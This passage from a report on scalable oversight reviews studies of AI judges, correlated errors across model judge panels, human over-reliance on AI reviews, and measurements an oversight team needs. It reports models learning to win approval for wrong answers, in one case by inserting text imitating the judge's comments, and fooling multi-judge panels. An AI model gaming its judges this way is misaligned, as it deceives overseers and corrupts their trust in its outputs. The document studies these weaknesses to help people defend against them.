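The original numbers are therefore a poor guide to ordinary training. They may be more informative about the hardest tasks, where an expert who cannot verify an answer is in much the same position as a reward model without access to the story.

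Experiments with AI judges show the danger more clearly. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. They averaged eight votes from the judge on each answer, but the model still learned to win approval for wrong answers, often by inserting text that imitated the judge's comments. Averaging reduced the randomness in the judge's votes but did not fix the weaknesses that the model exploited.

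Adding a critic trained to argue against each answer largely prevented this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without the critic and 77.3 percent with training on the true answers, and it held up as training continued. But this worked only when the critic had a word limit. Without one, the critic won nearly every time by writing at length.

Requiring several judges to approve does not solve the problem either. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a model against three AI judges at once, with the harshest judge setting the reward. The share of the model's wrong answers that all three judges approved rose from 41 to 73 percent, and a fourth judge not used in training approved wrong answers even more often. In a small test, approval of wrong answers fell to about 1 percent when a judge had to commit to its own answer before evaluating the model's. This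 supports the advice to have human reviewers record a judgement before seeing anyone else's, but the method works only if the judge can work out the correct answer.

### Shared blind spots among models

A developer might replace human layers with a panel of AI reviewers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how much independent information such a panel provides. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the panel is worth about

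k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. At the same correlation, 100 judges would be worth 2.5. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole set. Some of these items may have had a wrong answer key, which would make the judges look more alike in their errors than they were.

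Using models from different companies may not do much to reduce shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that correlation among models used as judges was about the same between companies as within them. Mixing leading commercial models with openly available ones worked best. If the best models increasingly make the same mistakes, adding a somewhat weaker model of a different kind could be more useful than adding another top one.

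Even a check by a different kind of AI system may not catch errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper type of AI judge, and found that both went wrong on the same rubric items. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The results don't show whether the judges shared a weakness or the human raters had followed unwritten conventions.

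Statistical methods can handle some bad judges. *RoPoLL* (2026) shows that a single corrupted judge can shift a simple average by any amount, and offers a way to combine scores that tolerates corruption in up to half the panel. This method cannot identify the truth when most of the panel shares a mistake. Checking whether a model contradicts itself has a similar limit. As *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, the check misses shared errors that are internally consistent.

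These studies measured overlap between models. For a mixed pipeline, it matters more how often people and models miss the same error, and there is little evidence on that. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, engineers rejected more tasks than AI agents and a researcher did, so the two groups at least applied different thresholds for rejecting tasks.

### Over-reliance

An AI reviewer can also make human reviewers less effective. Suppose a person finds 60 percent of errors and an AI finds 70 percent. If they work separately and miss errors independently, they find 88 percent together. If the person sees a clean AI report, checks less carefully, and finds only 20 percent of what the AI missed, the total falls to 76 percent.

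Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, found signs of such deference. Participants used the internet to research GPT-4's answers to difficult questions about law, surgery and the artificial language Lojban. Afterwards they were more confident in the answers, even when these were wrong. Giving some of them AI-written research questions did not help overall. In a preliminary experiment, people using an older model got 69 percent of questions right, while the model alone got 75 percent.

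Deference can look like successful oversight. Recchia and colleagues re-examined an earlier study in which people working with an AI had outperformed both unaided people and the AI alone. The participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI's answers to the rest. This strategy raises the score without anyone detecting the AI's mistakes, and it fails when the person no longer knows any of the answers.

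How the AI presents its findings also affects people's judgments. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people accepted more AI answers, including wrong ones, when they saw supporting explanations. The answers they accepted were least often wrong when they saw arguments both for and against. AI judges have a similar weakness. In the two pairs where a critic did not help, Elasky and colleagues found that the judge did far less of its own checking after receiving the critic's output. A feedback project could have its experts review each item before opening the AI's report, and occasionally show them a report that wrongly clears a faulty answer.

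### What an oversight team should measure

The team can learn little about any of these problems from an agreement rate or from the number of experts who approved an item. It would need at least the following measurements.

| Measurement | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Detection and false-alarm rates for each type of error | Give reviewers known errors, including real ones from the current model |
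| Share of errors that every layer misses | Have all the layers review the same known errors blind |
| Overlap between human and AI misses | Have people and AI reviewers check the same items separately |
| Effect of AI reports on people | Randomly assign reviewers a correct report, a misleading one or none |
| Change during training | Repeat the tests on outputs from successive versions of the model |
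| Accuracy on the questions a method actually asks | Sample questions from trained debaters and give them to a stronger team with more time |

The main obstacle is obtaining known errors. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) explains that tests of oversight methods need flawed solutions in which experts have confirmed both that an error exists and what it is, and that such labels are slow and expensive to produce. As with any seeded errors, the most useful errors are those the team's usual reviewers missed, such as predictions that later proved false or faults that specialists found only after days of work.

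The number of test questions also limits what the team can conclude. To be 95 percent confident that its judges are wrong on no more than 1 percent of questions, it needs about 300 test questions with no mistakes, or about 775 with three mistakes. If establishing each reference answer took ten hours at $130 an hour, 300 answers would cost $390,000. The result would apply only to questions like those in the test, so the team would have to test again whenever training changed what the model produced or what the debaters asked.
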